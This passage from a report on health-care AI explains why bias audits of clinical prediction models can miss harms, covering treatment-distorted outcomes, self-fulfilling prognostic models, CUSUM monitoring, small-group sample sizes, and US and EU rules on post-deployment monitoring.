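| Predicted returns | 400 | 400 |
| Returns if nobody got a visit | 400 | 500 |
| Patients visited | 550 | 800 |
| Actual returns | 290 | 290 |

An audit finds identical figures for the two groups and flags nothing. If the nurses later rely on the scores, group B will lose the extra visits that made up for the model's error.

Health systems run audits of this kind. *Developing and Applying the BE-FAIR Equity Framework* describes how the University of California, Davis assessed a model that helps find patients for care management. The team compared predicted with actual emergency visits and unplanned hospital stays by race and ethnicity, gender and neighborhood. This distortion can affect such a comparison whenever care managers keep some patients out of the hospital.

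### The potential-outcome correction

The correction by Neher and Wolfson uses potential outcomes, a standard tool for studying cause and effect. Each patient has two potential outcomes. Y⁰ is what would happen without treatment, and Y¹ is what would happen with it. The audit should check whether the average of Y⁰ minus the predicted risk is zero in every group, but nobody observes Y⁰ for patients who received treatment.

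Leaving out the treated patients does not solve this, because staff choose whom to treat. Suppose half of group B is frail, with a 70% risk of returning without a visit, and the other half has a 30% risk. The nurses visit 90% of the frail patients and 70% of the others. That leaves 50 frail patients without a visit, of whom 35 return, and 150 others, of whom 45 return. So 40% of the unvisited patients return (80 of 200), which matches the predicted risk. The model looks accurate, even though group B's true average risk without a visit is 50%.

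Weighting the patients who went without a visit gives the correct estimate. Only one in ten frail patients went without one, so each of those counts ten times. Three in ten of the other patients went without one, so each of those counts 3.33 times. The estimate is 35 × 10 + 45 × 3.33 = 500 returns.

Neher and Wolfson combine such weights with a second statistical model that predicts the outcome without treatment. In its usual form, the estimate for each patient is:

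estimated Y⁰ = m + [(1 − D) / (1 − e)] × (Y − m)

D is 1 for treated patients and 0 for the rest, Y is the actual outcome, e is the estimated probability of treatment, and m is the estimated risk without treatment. Both estimates use the patient's recorded features. Statisticians call the method doubly robust because it gives the right average in large samples if either e or m is correct.

Suppose m is 60% for frail patients when the true rate is 70%. It then predicts 300 returns among the 500 frail patients, which is 50 too few. Among the 50 who got no visit, it predicts 30 returns and 35 occur. Each of those five extra returns counts ten times, which adds the missing 50. If m is correct and e is wrong, the differences between Y and m average out to zero, so the wrong weights don't bias the estimate.

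The correction has other requirements that a hospital cannot fully check:

- The recorded features must include everything that affects both the choice of treatment and the outcome. If nurses visit patients who look unwell and nobody writes that down, the estimate is wrong.
- Every kind of patient must have some chance of going untreated. If the nurses visit all frail patients, the data contain nothing about how frail patients fare without a visit.
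- The hospital must know who received treatment, and the treatment must mean roughly the same thing for everyone.

In Neher and Wolfson's simulations, staff treated one group more often than another at the same level of risk, and treatment cut the risk by 90%. A patient with a 30% risk had a 30% chance of treatment in the first group and about a 68% chance in the second. As a result, about 22% of such patients in the first group would have had the event, compared with about 12% in the second. Without the correction, even a perfect model would have seemed to overestimate risk much more in the second group. With the correction, the method's rate of false flags stayed at the intended level, though under the favorable conditions described earlier.

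This correction does not address a related problem in the sepsis study. The study counted patients as having sepsis only if their organs were failing and a doctor had ordered both a culture and antibiotics. Alerts were live during the study, so an alert could prompt the orders that later made it count as correct. If doctors ignored alerts for one group, some of that group's sepsis cases would never enter the data, and the model would not appear to have missed them. The overall rate of sepsis did not change after the hospitals introduced the new model, which suggests that any such effect was small on average but is weak evidence about individual groups.

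Wong and colleagues also audited the model for bias by age, sex, race and ethnicity, and found almost nothing. They compared only each group's scores and AUC, so the audit could not detect unequal sensitivity at the alert threshold. Some groups were also small. One health system had 32 Asian patients with sepsis and another had 30.

### A harmful model that stays accurate

Treatment can also make a harmful model look better. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical cancer center that gives radiotherapy to all patients near the end of life. To spare some of them the side effects, the center starts using a model to treat only those with the longest predicted survival. The model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumors die sooner, so they no longer get radiotherapy, even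 though their tumors respond best to it. These patients now die even sooner, which fits the model's prediction and makes them easier to tell apart from the others.

The researchers call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises once doctors use it, and harmful if a group of patients fares worse than before. A model can be both, and it can harm some groups far more than others. The next table adds invented numbers to the example. With radiotherapy, 60% of patients with slow-growing tumors and 40% of those with fast-growing tumors survive six months. Without it, 60% and 25% do.

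| | Group G | Group H |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| With a fast-growing tumor | 700 | 300 |
| Alive after six months if all get radiotherapy | 460 | 540 |
| Alive after six months if the model decides | 355 | 495 |
| Extra deaths | 105 | 45 |
| AUC before the center used the model | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| AUC afterwards | 0.66 | 0.65 |

An audit that compares AUCs finds that they are almost equal in the two groups and have improved in both, although the model has caused more than twice as many deaths in group G.

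A calibration audit would show that the model predicted 460 survivors in group G when there were only 355. The usual remedy would be to retrain the model on recent patients. The retrained model would predict 25% survival for fast-growing tumors, which is now correct, and calibration would be perfect in both groups. But the center would continue to withhold radiotherapy from the same patients, and every later audit would be empty.

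Van Amsterdam and colleagues also proved, more generally, that if a model is perfectly calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, then either it changed nobody's treatment or it changed treatment only where that made no difference. A model that helps patients must therefore lose some calibration, at least until someone retrains it.

A change in AUC can mean benefit or harm, depending on what doctors did before and whom they treat now:

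| Treatment before the model | Treatment with the model | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Patients at high risk | Harm | Benefit |
| Everybody | Patients at high risk | Benefit | Harm |
| Nobody | Patients with the best outlook | Benefit | Harm |
| Everybody | Patients with the best outlook | Harm | Benefit |

A readmission program that offers new home visits to high-risk patients belongs in the first row. If the visits work, the AUC falls, because many patients with high scores avoid readmission. An audit might then flag the group that the program helped most.

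The proofs cover a simple situation in which the model uses a single yes-or-no feature and doctors follow a fixed threshold, having previously treated either everyone or no one. In the researchers' simulations, harmful self-fulfilling models did not require extreme treatment effects, and the AUC sometimes rose by more than 0.1. The researchers do not report a real hospital where this happened. They point out that doctors use prognostic scores in small cell lung cancer to avoid treating patients too aggressively when their outlook is poor, so the conditions for this harm exist.

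### Stanford's audit of its own models

Most hospitals do not publish their bias audits. An exception is Stanford, where *Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models* (Lu, Sattler and colleagues, 2022) reports audits of two models that the hospital was using or considering for advance care planning, which means talking with seriously ill patients about the care they want near the end of life. Both models predict death within a year. One came from Epic, and Stanford built the other for hospitalized patients.

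To avoid waiting a year or more, the researchers asked doctors whether they would be surprised if a patient died within one year (two years in primary care). If the doctor would not be surprised, the patient counted as someone the model should flag. The table shows how many of these patients each model flagged. "Hispanic patients" includes only Hispanic patients whose race was recorded as "other", the larger of the two Hispanic categories in these data.

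| Setting | Model | Records | All patients flagged | Hispanic patients flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary care | Epic | 338 | 25 of 68 | 0 of 1 |
| Cancer wards | Epic | 150 | 28 of 105 | 2 of 22 |
| Cancer wards | Stanford | 114 | 70 of 79 | No significant difference |
| General wards | Epic | 305 | 26 of 133 | 1 of 8 |
| General wards | Stanford | 225 | 68 of 99 | 2 of 6 |

On the cancer wards, Epic's model flagged two of the nine Hispanic women and none of the 13 Hispanic men whom doctors considered at risk. Neither model performed differently for men and women overall, so a comparison by sex alone would not have shown this.

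The evidence is weaker than it looks because an exact test comparing 2 of 22 Hispanic patients with 26 of 83 other patients gives a p-value of about 0.055, with no correction for the many groups the researchers compared. Some patients also appear more than once because they returned to the hospital. The calibration results are more convincing. Doctors considered 22 of the Hispanic patients at risk, about seven times as many as the model's scores implied, compared with three times as many for all patients.

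The researchers calculated how many patients they needed to measure overall calibration, but not to compare groups. They needed 19 patients for the cancer wards, which is far too few for a comparison. Even with the 105 at-risk records they obtained, they could reliably detect only a gap of about 30 percentage points or more for Hispanic patients. The model flagged 27% of at-risk patients overall, so it could have missed almost all at-risk Hispanic patients and still passed the audit. Primary care had only one at-risk Hispanic patient, so any result there would have been meaningless.

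The doctors' answers are also a proxy label. Lu and colleagues cite a review of 16 studies in which doctors' answers to this question identified between 12% and 93% of the patients who went on to die. When the model and the doctors disagree about Hispanic patients, either could be wrong. The researchers think the model probably underestimated the risk, but say they cannot be certain. The doctors could also see the Stanford model's flags, and one sometimes checked them before answering, which favors that model.

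On the cancer and general wards, the audit of Epic's model left out about a quarter of the patients with a doctor's answer, and the audit of Stanford's left out about 45%, mostly because they had no matching score. If these patients differed from those included, the results may not apply to them.

The audit took an average of 115 hours of work for each of the three settings, over eight to ten months. In the settings where the team had to ask doctors for their answers, it spent about 24 hours on requests and another 24 hours arranging gifts of chocolate for those who replied. The researchers estimate that repeating the audit would take about 75 hours. All ten clinicians and program leaders who saw the results said that performance by subgroup would affect their decision to use a model, and eight named poor demographic data as a barrier to routine audits. Lu and colleagues add that a favorable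 audit does not by itself prevent unfair treatment.

### What hospitals check

Few hospitals are likely to spend that much time on every model. Nong and colleagues analyzed a 2023 survey of 2,425 US hospitals in *Health Affairs*. About 65% of the hospitals used predictive models, according to the University of Minnesota School of Public Health, and 44% of those had evaluated them for bias, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*. Local testing was more common in hospitals that had built their own models, had higher profit margins or belonged to a larger system, as Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports.

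Chang and colleagues report 73% for the same year and apparently the same survey. The 44% figure seems to include only those that had evaluated all or most of their models, because that share is also 44% in Chang and colleagues' data. Another 29% had evaluated some or a few, which brings the total to 73%. By 2024, 82% had evaluated at least some models for accuracy, and 79% had evaluated or monitored some after introducing them.

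These figures don't measure how well hospitals checked for bias. A hospital that compared men with women once and a hospital that repeated Stanford's audit would both count as having checked. Only about half of the hospitals responded in 2024, and one person answered for each hospital, typically the head of information technology. The published results also don't show how many checks were empty or how large a disparity had to be for the checks to detect it.

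Hospitals that don't test a model themselves depend on its supplier. In 2024, 80% of hospitals with predictive AI used models from the company that supplies their electronic records system. *Validation of a Proprietary Deterioration Index Model and Performance in Hospitalized Adults* examined one such model, which hundreds of hospitals have adopted to spot patients who are getting worse. Its supplier, Epic, did not report how well the model performed by race, ethnicity, age or sex.

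Some health AI also needs authorization from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* (Conteh, Kapucu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the FDA had authorized more than 1,451 AI-enabled devices by the end of 2025. The FDA collects reports of injuries and malfunctions involving medical devices, but these are poorly suited to finding disparities, because each report describes one incident and a disparity is a difference between rates. Ten reports about Black patients and twenty about White patients can't show a disparity unless we also know how many patients in each group the device was used on. Staff may also never report a missed alert, because they don't know that the model should have flagged the patient.

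Nobody knows how often a model that passes a bias audit later causes unequal outcomes. To estimate this, researchers would need audit results for many models, including empty results, and data on each group's care and health before and after hospitals introduced the models. Even then, a gap that widened afterward might have another cause, such as a clinic closure or a change in insurance.

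## Monitoring after deployment: what would catch the harms an audit misses

Post-deployment monitoring repeatedly measures a model's performance and effects while it is in use, so it can catch problems that an audit before deployment can't observe, such as alerts that staff ignore or home visits that never take place. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review that found a monitoring plan for only 9% of AI health tools registered with the FDA, and describes existing monitoring as often manual, sporadic and reactive. Stanford HAI's *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (2026) reports that most radiology AI in use lacks robust monitoring, although radiology accounts for the largest share of FDA-approved health AI.

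### What to log

The hospital with the readmission model should build its log from the list of all patients who go home, because a list of scores leaves out patients the model never scored. The table shows what the hospital could record for each patient.

| Log entry | Harm it can reveal | Who responds |
|---|---|---|
| No score, and the reason | One group goes unscored more often | Data team |
| Score, threshold and model version | An update or a stricter threshold costs one group more of its alerts | Person responsible for the model |
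| Alert and staff response | Staff act on fewer of one group's alerts | Head of discharge planning |
| Care offered and care received | Visits do not reach the district where one group lives | Head of home nursing |
| Return to any hospital, or death at home | The model misses more of one group's cases | Person responsible for the model, with a senior doctor |
| Race, sex, age, insurance and language, including "unknown" | Any of these harms, in groups that the first audit merged or left out | Whoever runs the step where the gap opens |

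*A global log for medical AI* (2025) proposes a standard record of every use of a model, with the inputs, outputs, outcomes and user feedback. That would cover most of the table. But the record would miss any patient the model was never run on, so the hospital still needs the full list of discharges.

The log should also record the time and setting of each alert. Viswanadham and colleagues found that the type of visit and the time of day predicted clinicians' responses better than the patient's race or sex did, and that clinicians responded less often in busy periods. If patients from one group tend to go home on the busiest days, the hospital may need more planners on those days.

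### Reliable outcomes from a sample

If the recorded outcome is a poor proxy for health in one group, recording more of these outcomes only repeats the error. The hospital therefore needs clinicians to find out what happened to a sample of patients, regardless of what the model predicted for them.

Suppose a subgroup has 1,000 discharges a year and the model flags 150 of them. Reviewers check all 150, plus a random 170 of the other 850, and look for patients who needed hospital care within 30 days, wherever they got it. They find 75 among the flagged patients and 7 among the 170. Each of the 170 represents five unflagged patients, so the model missed an estimated 35 cases, and its estimated sensitivity is 75 out of 110, or 68%. One more case among the 170 would lower the estimate to 65%. If the reviewers had checked only flagged patients, they would have found none of the missed cases.

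*Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference* (Gao and Gronsbell, 2025) reports that labeling a single discharge summary can take up to ten minutes and often involves several clinicians. At ten minutes each, the 320 reviews for this one subgroup would take about 53 hours.

A hospital might save time by letting a language model judge the records. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) warns that both an automated judge and the clinical AI it checks can change after deployment, for example when the judge's developer updates it. Rerunning the judge on a fixed set of cases labeled by clinicians shows whether its behavior on those cases has changed, but not whether it is reliable for the hospital's current patients. The paper therefore recommends that clinicians also review new cases, some random and some high-risk, and include outputs that the judge rejected.

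### Estimating a gap from few labels

Gao and Gronsbell's method for filling in missing outcomes, mentioned earlier, is called Infairness and is a form of semi-supervised estimation. It works as follows:

1. Reviewers label a random sample of patients.
2. Within each group, a statistical model uses the labeled patients to estimate the probability of the outcome from the risk score and other recorded facts.
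3. The auditor applies this model to all unlabeled patients.
4. The auditor adds up the probabilities for flagged patients and divides by the sum for all patients in the group. The result is the estimated sensitivity.

In the example, step 3 might give the 150 flagged patients an average probability of 50% and the 850 others an average of 4%. We would then expect 75 cases among the flagged patients and 34 among the rest, so the estimated sensitivity is 75/109, or 69%.

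When Gao and Gronsbell audited a model that identifies depression in patient records, the method reduced the variance of the estimates by up to 64%. A 64% reduction is equivalent to having 2.8 times as many labels. If the statistical model in step 2 is wrong, the estimate still approaches the true gap with enough data, but the gain in precision is no longer guaranteed.

The method assumes that the labeled patients are a random sample, so a hospital that deliberately reviews more high-risk patients can't simply add them to the sample. Each group also needs enough labels, which are hardest to get for the smallest groups. The method saves reviewers' time, but it doesn't help if the hospital already knows every patient's outcome. In that case, the number of cases limits how precise the results can be.

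### Which gaps to track

Testing six measures in 20 groups would produce about six false flags in every round, so the hospital should choose in advance a few gaps that will trigger an alert. For the readmission model, these could be gaps in the share of patients with a score, sensitivity at the threshold staff use, the share of flagged patients who get a visit, and the share who return. The hospital can report other figures without attaching alerts to them.

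Dolin and colleagues propose to treat monitoring as a series of statistical tests with known error rates. Two of them concern performance:

- Has performance fallen since deployment by more than a tolerated amount?
- Is performance now below a fixed minimum?

Only the fixed minimum can reveal that the model has served a group badly from the start. The hospital would have to apply that minimum to each group separately, because an average over all patients can hide a decline in one group.

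A month without an alarm on either test is another empty result. Dolin and colleagues describe the first test as useful for demonstrating sustained performance, but the hospital would need an equivalence test to demonstrate that.

They also propose testing whether errors now fall on different kinds of patients than before. This can reveal a change even if the overall error rate stays the same, for instance because the model has improved for one group and worsened for another. But they list finding the affected group as an open problem, along with scarce labels and gradual declines. They argue for an approach and do not report a hospital trial.

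### When to raise an alarm

A gap measured each month jumps around by chance. An alarm after every large jump would be false too often, while a limit high enough to prevent this would miss a modest but lasting decline. A CUSUM chart (short for cumulative sum) adds up small excesses over time. Roy and colleagues use this version:

Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + Sₜ − μ₀ − κ)

Sₜ is the gap in the current period, μ₀ is the average gap in an earlier baseline period, and κ is an allowance for small fluctuations. The sum Cₜ starts at zero and never falls below it. The alarm goes off when Cₜ reaches a threshold h.

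Suppose the baseline gap is 4 points, the allowance is 2 and the threshold is 15. Each month, the running total rises by the number of points the gap is above 6, or falls by the number it is below 6.

| Month | Gap (points) | Change | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 9 | +3 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | −3 | 0 |
| 4 | 10 | +4 | 4 |
| 5 | 12 | +6 | 10 |
| 6 | 8 | +2 | 12 |
| 7 | 11 | +5 | 17 (alarm) |

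The gap never exceeded 12 points, so a 15-point limit on single months would not have triggered an alarm. If the true gap rises by 6 points and stays there, the sum grows by about 4 points a month and sets off the alarm in about four months. A lasting rise of 2 points or less would set it off only by chance.

If the audit missed a 15-point disparity, that disparity becomes part of the baseline, μ₀, and the chart won't flag it. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) tested a CUSUM monitor with a fixed limit of 0.1 on 21 combinations of model and dataset, mostly from outside health care. The monitor flagged nine almost at once because their gaps had been too large from the start, and it never flagged seven others. In one of those seven, a simulated decline raised the gap from 0.01 to about 0.13, but the excess over the limit didn't accumulate enough to trigger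 an alarm before the test ended.

### How well a monitor caught planted shifts

Roy and colleagues tested their monitor on the synthetic patients described earlier. It compared patients on Medicaid or without insurance with commercially insured patients, in windows of 1,200 patients. After 20 windows, they gradually suppressed the model's correct alerts for the Medicaid and uninsured patients. They ran 48 such tests (16 diseases in three randomly generated populations) and repeated them with three alarm thresholds.

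| Average threshold (points) | Shifts caught | Average delay (windows) | False alarms | Windows per false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 41 of 48 | 1.5 | 59 | 10 |
| 31 | 40 of 48 | 2.5 | 27 | 21 |
| 41 | 38 of 48 | 2.9 | 11 | 52 |

At the middle threshold, the alarm came after an average of 2.5 windows, by which time the model had scored about 3,000 patients. This average understates the delay because it leaves out the eight shifts that the monitor missed. A hospital that scores 20,000 patients a year would fill about 17 windows a year, so it could expect a false alarm about every 15 months from one chart, or about 16 a year from 20 charts.

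The errors depended far more on the population than on the disease. At the middle threshold, all 27 false alarms came from one of the three populations, and seven of the eight missed shifts came from another. Roy and colleagues point out that the gap fluctuated most in the population with the seven missed shifts, and that their monitor sets a higher threshold when the baseline fluctuates more. That can't be the whole explanation, because the monitor missed those seven shifts at every threshold, including the lowest.

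Three populations are enough to show that a threshold that works in one hospital may not work in another, but too few to tell which features of a hospital's patients would make a monitor fail. Roy and colleagues advise users to decide how many false alarms they can accept, set the threshold using data from their own patients, and reset it when their patient population changes.

Conditions were also fairly easy because the monitored group made up about 30% of patients. A subgroup making up 5% of patients would have 60 patients in a window and, if 10% of them have the condition, six cases. Each case would change the measured sensitivity by about 17 points. The monitor's baseline also included a gap of about 20 points, which counted as normal.

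### When treatment changes the outcomes

Visits that prevent readmissions distort monitoring just as they distort a repeated audit. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) presents a CUSUM method for this situation. One option is to monitor only patients who received standard care, and to compare predictions with outcomes among patients with similar characteristics. This works if the recorded characteristics account for everything that affects both treatment and outcome, or if any bias introduced by the choice of whom to treat stays constant over time.

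The second condition is easier to meet. Nurses can visit patients who look unwell without recording that impression, as long as they keep doing so to the same extent. The resulting bias then stays constant and cancels out when the hospital looks for changes, but a disparity that existed from the start may remain hidden. The condition may fail if nurses gradually come to rely on the score more than on their own impression. The researchers add that the method has the most power when treatment does not hide the patients for whom the model has declined most. If nurses visit nearly all of those patients, few are left to monitor.

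### How long a small group has to wait

Suppose a hospital uses a model to score 20,000 patients a year. If 5% belong to a subgroup and 10% of those have the condition, the subgroup has 100 cases a year. Detecting a 10-point gap in sensitivity with 80% power takes about 190 cases, as calculated earlier, so the hospital would need almost two years of data. If the gap is real, the model will miss about 19 more cases in that time than it would with equal sensitivity. Correcting for comparisons across 20 groups raises the requirement to about 420 cases, which would take more than four years to collect, and the supplier will probably have changed the model by then.

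Gaps in earlier steps, such as who gets a score or a visit, can show up much sooner because more patients contribute data. If 95% of other patients get a score but only 85% of the subgroup do, the hospital needs about 100 patients from the subgroup to detect the gap with the same power. At 1,000 subgroup patients a year, that takes about five weeks. Such a gap does not prove that anyone's health suffered, but the hospital can often fix it before knowing whether anyone was harmed.

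### Pooling data across hospitals

Ten hospitals of this size would together have 1,000 cases a year in the subgroup and reach 190 in about ten weeks. Each could send counts of flagged and missed cases by group, without sharing patient records.

*AI Safety in Health Systems* (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026) describes an early example from radiology, a registry in which the American College of Radiology automatically collects outcome data on certain AI tools from participating organizations. The registry sends each organization its own results and can identify broad trends faster than any one organization could.

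Pooling works only if the hospitals use the same version of the model, similar thresholds and the same definition of a case. It can also hide a local problem. If the model's sensitivity for the subgroup is 20 points too low in one of the ten hospitals and normal in the other nine, the pooled gap is only 2 points. The registry should therefore show how results vary between hospitals, although each hospital's own figures are too imprecise to confirm or rule out a local problem. Hospitals may also hesitate, for legal reasons, to share evidence of harm. Joyce and colleagues suggest that lawmakers consider liability protections for those that do share it.

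### Staggered and randomized rollout

A hospital can separate the model's effect on outcomes from other causes, which even a complete log can't do, by introducing the model on its wards in random order and comparing wards with and without alerts over the same months. Suppose that on wards without alerts, 20% of patients in each group return to the hospital, while on wards with alerts, 16% of group A and 20% of group B return. The model then helps only group A, even if it is equally sensitive in both groups. Wards still waiting for the model also show how patients fare without it, which makes the distortion caused by treatment easier to correct.

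A trial can still miss benefits to small groups. If a subgroup has 1,000 patients a year, half of them on wards with alerts, and 10% of those on wards without alerts return, a one-year trial could reliably detect a benefit only if the alerts cut returns by about half or more. Because wards differ, the reduction would have to be even larger. Staff who move between wards also take their new habits with them, which makes the model's effect look smaller. Once every ward has the model, the hospital can no longer run this comparison, but it can still randomize an update or a new threshold.

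Such trials are uncommon. *AI Triage in Primary Care* reports that studies of AI triage in general practice almost never use randomized groups of clinics or controlled comparisons over time. In hospital care, however, Healthcare Innovation's *VAMOS Collaborative* reports that a team at Vanderbilt University Medical Center is running randomized trials, including one of AI-driven decision support meant to prevent blood clots in patients.

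### Reports from patients and staff

Patients can report harms that the log doesn't record, such as a nurse arriving without an interpreter. Joyce and colleagues note that patients and families are typically early to notice harm in health care, but that AI tools are largely invisible to them. A patient who never got a visit doesn't know that a model gave them a low score, and staff may blame the missed visit on something else.

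Duke Health has added an AI flag to its safety reports. When someone reports an event that may involve AI, a clinical reviewer and a monitor from the AI governance team join the usual investigation. A separate register collects concerns that are not safety events, including concerns about fairness. These changes make AI-related reports easier to find, but they don't make disparities easier to measure, because the number of reports also depends on who knows how to complain and which languages they can use. Duke's dashboards sort events by severity, AI tool and location. Like the FDA's incident reports, they could reveal unequal harm only if combined with the number of patients in each group.

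### Who must act

An alarm helps patients only if someone has the authority and the time to respond. At Duke, each AI tool has a clinical owner and a model owner, who carry out any correction. Joyce and colleagues recommend that a separate team oversee the people who run a tool, and that hospitals decide in advance when to pause it and what staff will do while it is offline. Without a substitute, pausing the readmission model could take visits away from patients it does identify correctly.

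Stanford Health Care also uses a monitoring framework designed to lead to action. *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) divides monitoring into three parts: whether the system runs properly, whether it stays accurate, and whether it still benefits clinicians and patients. Each plan states what to measure, when to review it, who is responsible and what to do if a measure changes.

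If an alarm goes off for the readmission model, it would be sensible to check first for a software update or missing data, and then review a fresh sample of patients. If the gap is real, the remedy depends on where it arises. For example, retraining the model won't help patients in a district that the nurses don't serve.

Vanderbilt has built its own monitoring system, VAMOS. The University of California, San Francisco, says it is developing an automated platform to check whether AI across its health system is effective, safe and unbiased. Little published evidence shows that such programs find gaps between groups, and even less shows that they close them. The review *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* found that only a handful of studies compared performance by race, sex or socioeconomic status. Those studies found that calibration changed over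 time and false positive rates differed between groups. Researchers who suspect a problem may be more likely to look for one, so these studies don't show how common such gaps are.

### What the rules require

None of the main US and EU rules on health AI explicitly requires a hospital to monitor outcomes by patient group.

The closest US rule is section 92.210 of the regulations in eCFR's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (2024), which implement section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act. The section, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools*, prohibits covered organizations from discriminating through patient care decision support tools by race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability. These organizations also have an ongoing duty to make "reasonable efforts" to identify tools whose inputs measure any of these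 characteristics, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools.

The duty to identify tools therefore depends on the model's inputs, not on what happens to patients. It would not cover a model that predicts cost without using race, age or any other listed characteristic, although the general prohibition still applies. Income and type of insurance are not on the list.

A federal court struck down parts of the 2024 regulations in October 2025, and the health department published a notice of the decision the following June (HHS, 2026). LeadingAge's *HHS No Longer Enforcing Prohibition Against Gender Identity Discrimination* explains that the ruling concerns gender identity, so the duties on race, age and disability remain.

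HHS has also narrowed its protections under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers race, color and national origin. KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) describes a 2026 rule that ended HHS's practice of counting disparate impact as discrimination. A practice has a disparate impact when it treats everyone alike on paper but harms one group more. Most bias audits look for this kind of unintended difference.

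A 2024 federal transparency rule required suppliers of certified health record software to tell users about the predictive models they supply, including how they check validity and fairness over time, but it did not require them to monitor the models. In December 2025, HHS proposed removing these AI disclosure requirements as part of a broader cut in certification requirements. Landi (2026), in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*, reports that the final rule of October 2026 kept most of the proposal's core aims but was much less sweeping. Yesil (2026), in *HHS AI Rule Shifts Evaluation Risk to Hospitals*, argues that the looser rules leave hospitals to vet clinical AI themselves. Hospitals can protect themselves by requiring disclosure in their contracts, and Runquist (2026), in *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias*, provides sample clauses.

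Dolin and colleagues note that the FDA's guidance on medical software encourages monitoring of real-world performance. In September 2025, the agency asked for public comments on how to measure the performance of AI devices in use. Neither the guidance nor the request requires hospitals to compare performance across patient groups, and many administrative and documentation tools fall outside the FDA's authority.

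The EU AI Act of 2024 goes further. Its strictest duties apply to high-risk AI, which includes many AI medical devices and systems for emergency triage. Article 10 requires developers to examine their data for possible biases, and Article 72 requires them to collect and analyze performance data throughout the product's life. Article 26 requires hospitals to monitor the system according to the developer's instructions. The Act does not explicitly require comparing patient outcomes by group, though a developer probably could not check for continuing bias without doing so. These duties were originally due to start in August 2026 for triage systems and August 2027 for medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027 and August 2028, respectively, so hospitals need to check which date applies to each product.

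### The case against heavy monitoring

Monitoring uses money and staff that could otherwise go to patient care. Stanford's researchers estimated that a repeat audit would take 75 hours. At that rate, checking 20 models every quarter would take 6,000 hours a year, or about three full-time employees. The same salaries could pay for nurses, and more home visits might do more for the patients the model misses than measuring the gap precisely would.

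The Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI) points out that most health systems lack the staff and funding to monitor outcomes comprehensively, and that hospitals cannot yet buy ready-made tools that continuously track performance by subgroup. The VAMOS collaborative aims to provide shared open-source software, which could lower the cost of the calculations but not of the chart reviews.

False alarms add to the work, since each one leads to an investigation. After a dozen of them, staff may ignore the monitor, as they would a sepsis alert that is usually wrong. Monitoring also puts privacy at risk, because the log links race, insurance and health outcomes for every patient. A table that lists two patients in a small group may be enough to identify them. Some patients may therefore refuse to state their race or language, which increases the number of patients no audit can classify.

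Monitoring is hardest for small hospitals, which have fewer analysts and fewer cases. If it became a condition for using AI, some of them might give up useful models. Joyce and colleagues warn of an "AI divide" between communities if less wealthy health systems don't get technical support. But exempting small hospitals also has a drawback, because some of them treat many patients, including the uninsured, about whom large datasets contain little information.

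Joyce and colleagues suggest simple user feedback and occasional reviews for low-risk tools, and closer monitoring for riskier ones. Runquist also proposes a tiered approach for small hospitals and those that serve many poor patients. A small hospital could automatically count who gets a score, an alert and a visit, since most of these data already exist and gaps in them show up quickly. It could limit chart reviews to the one or two models whose errors do the most harm, and send its counts to a shared registry instead of testing small groups on its own.
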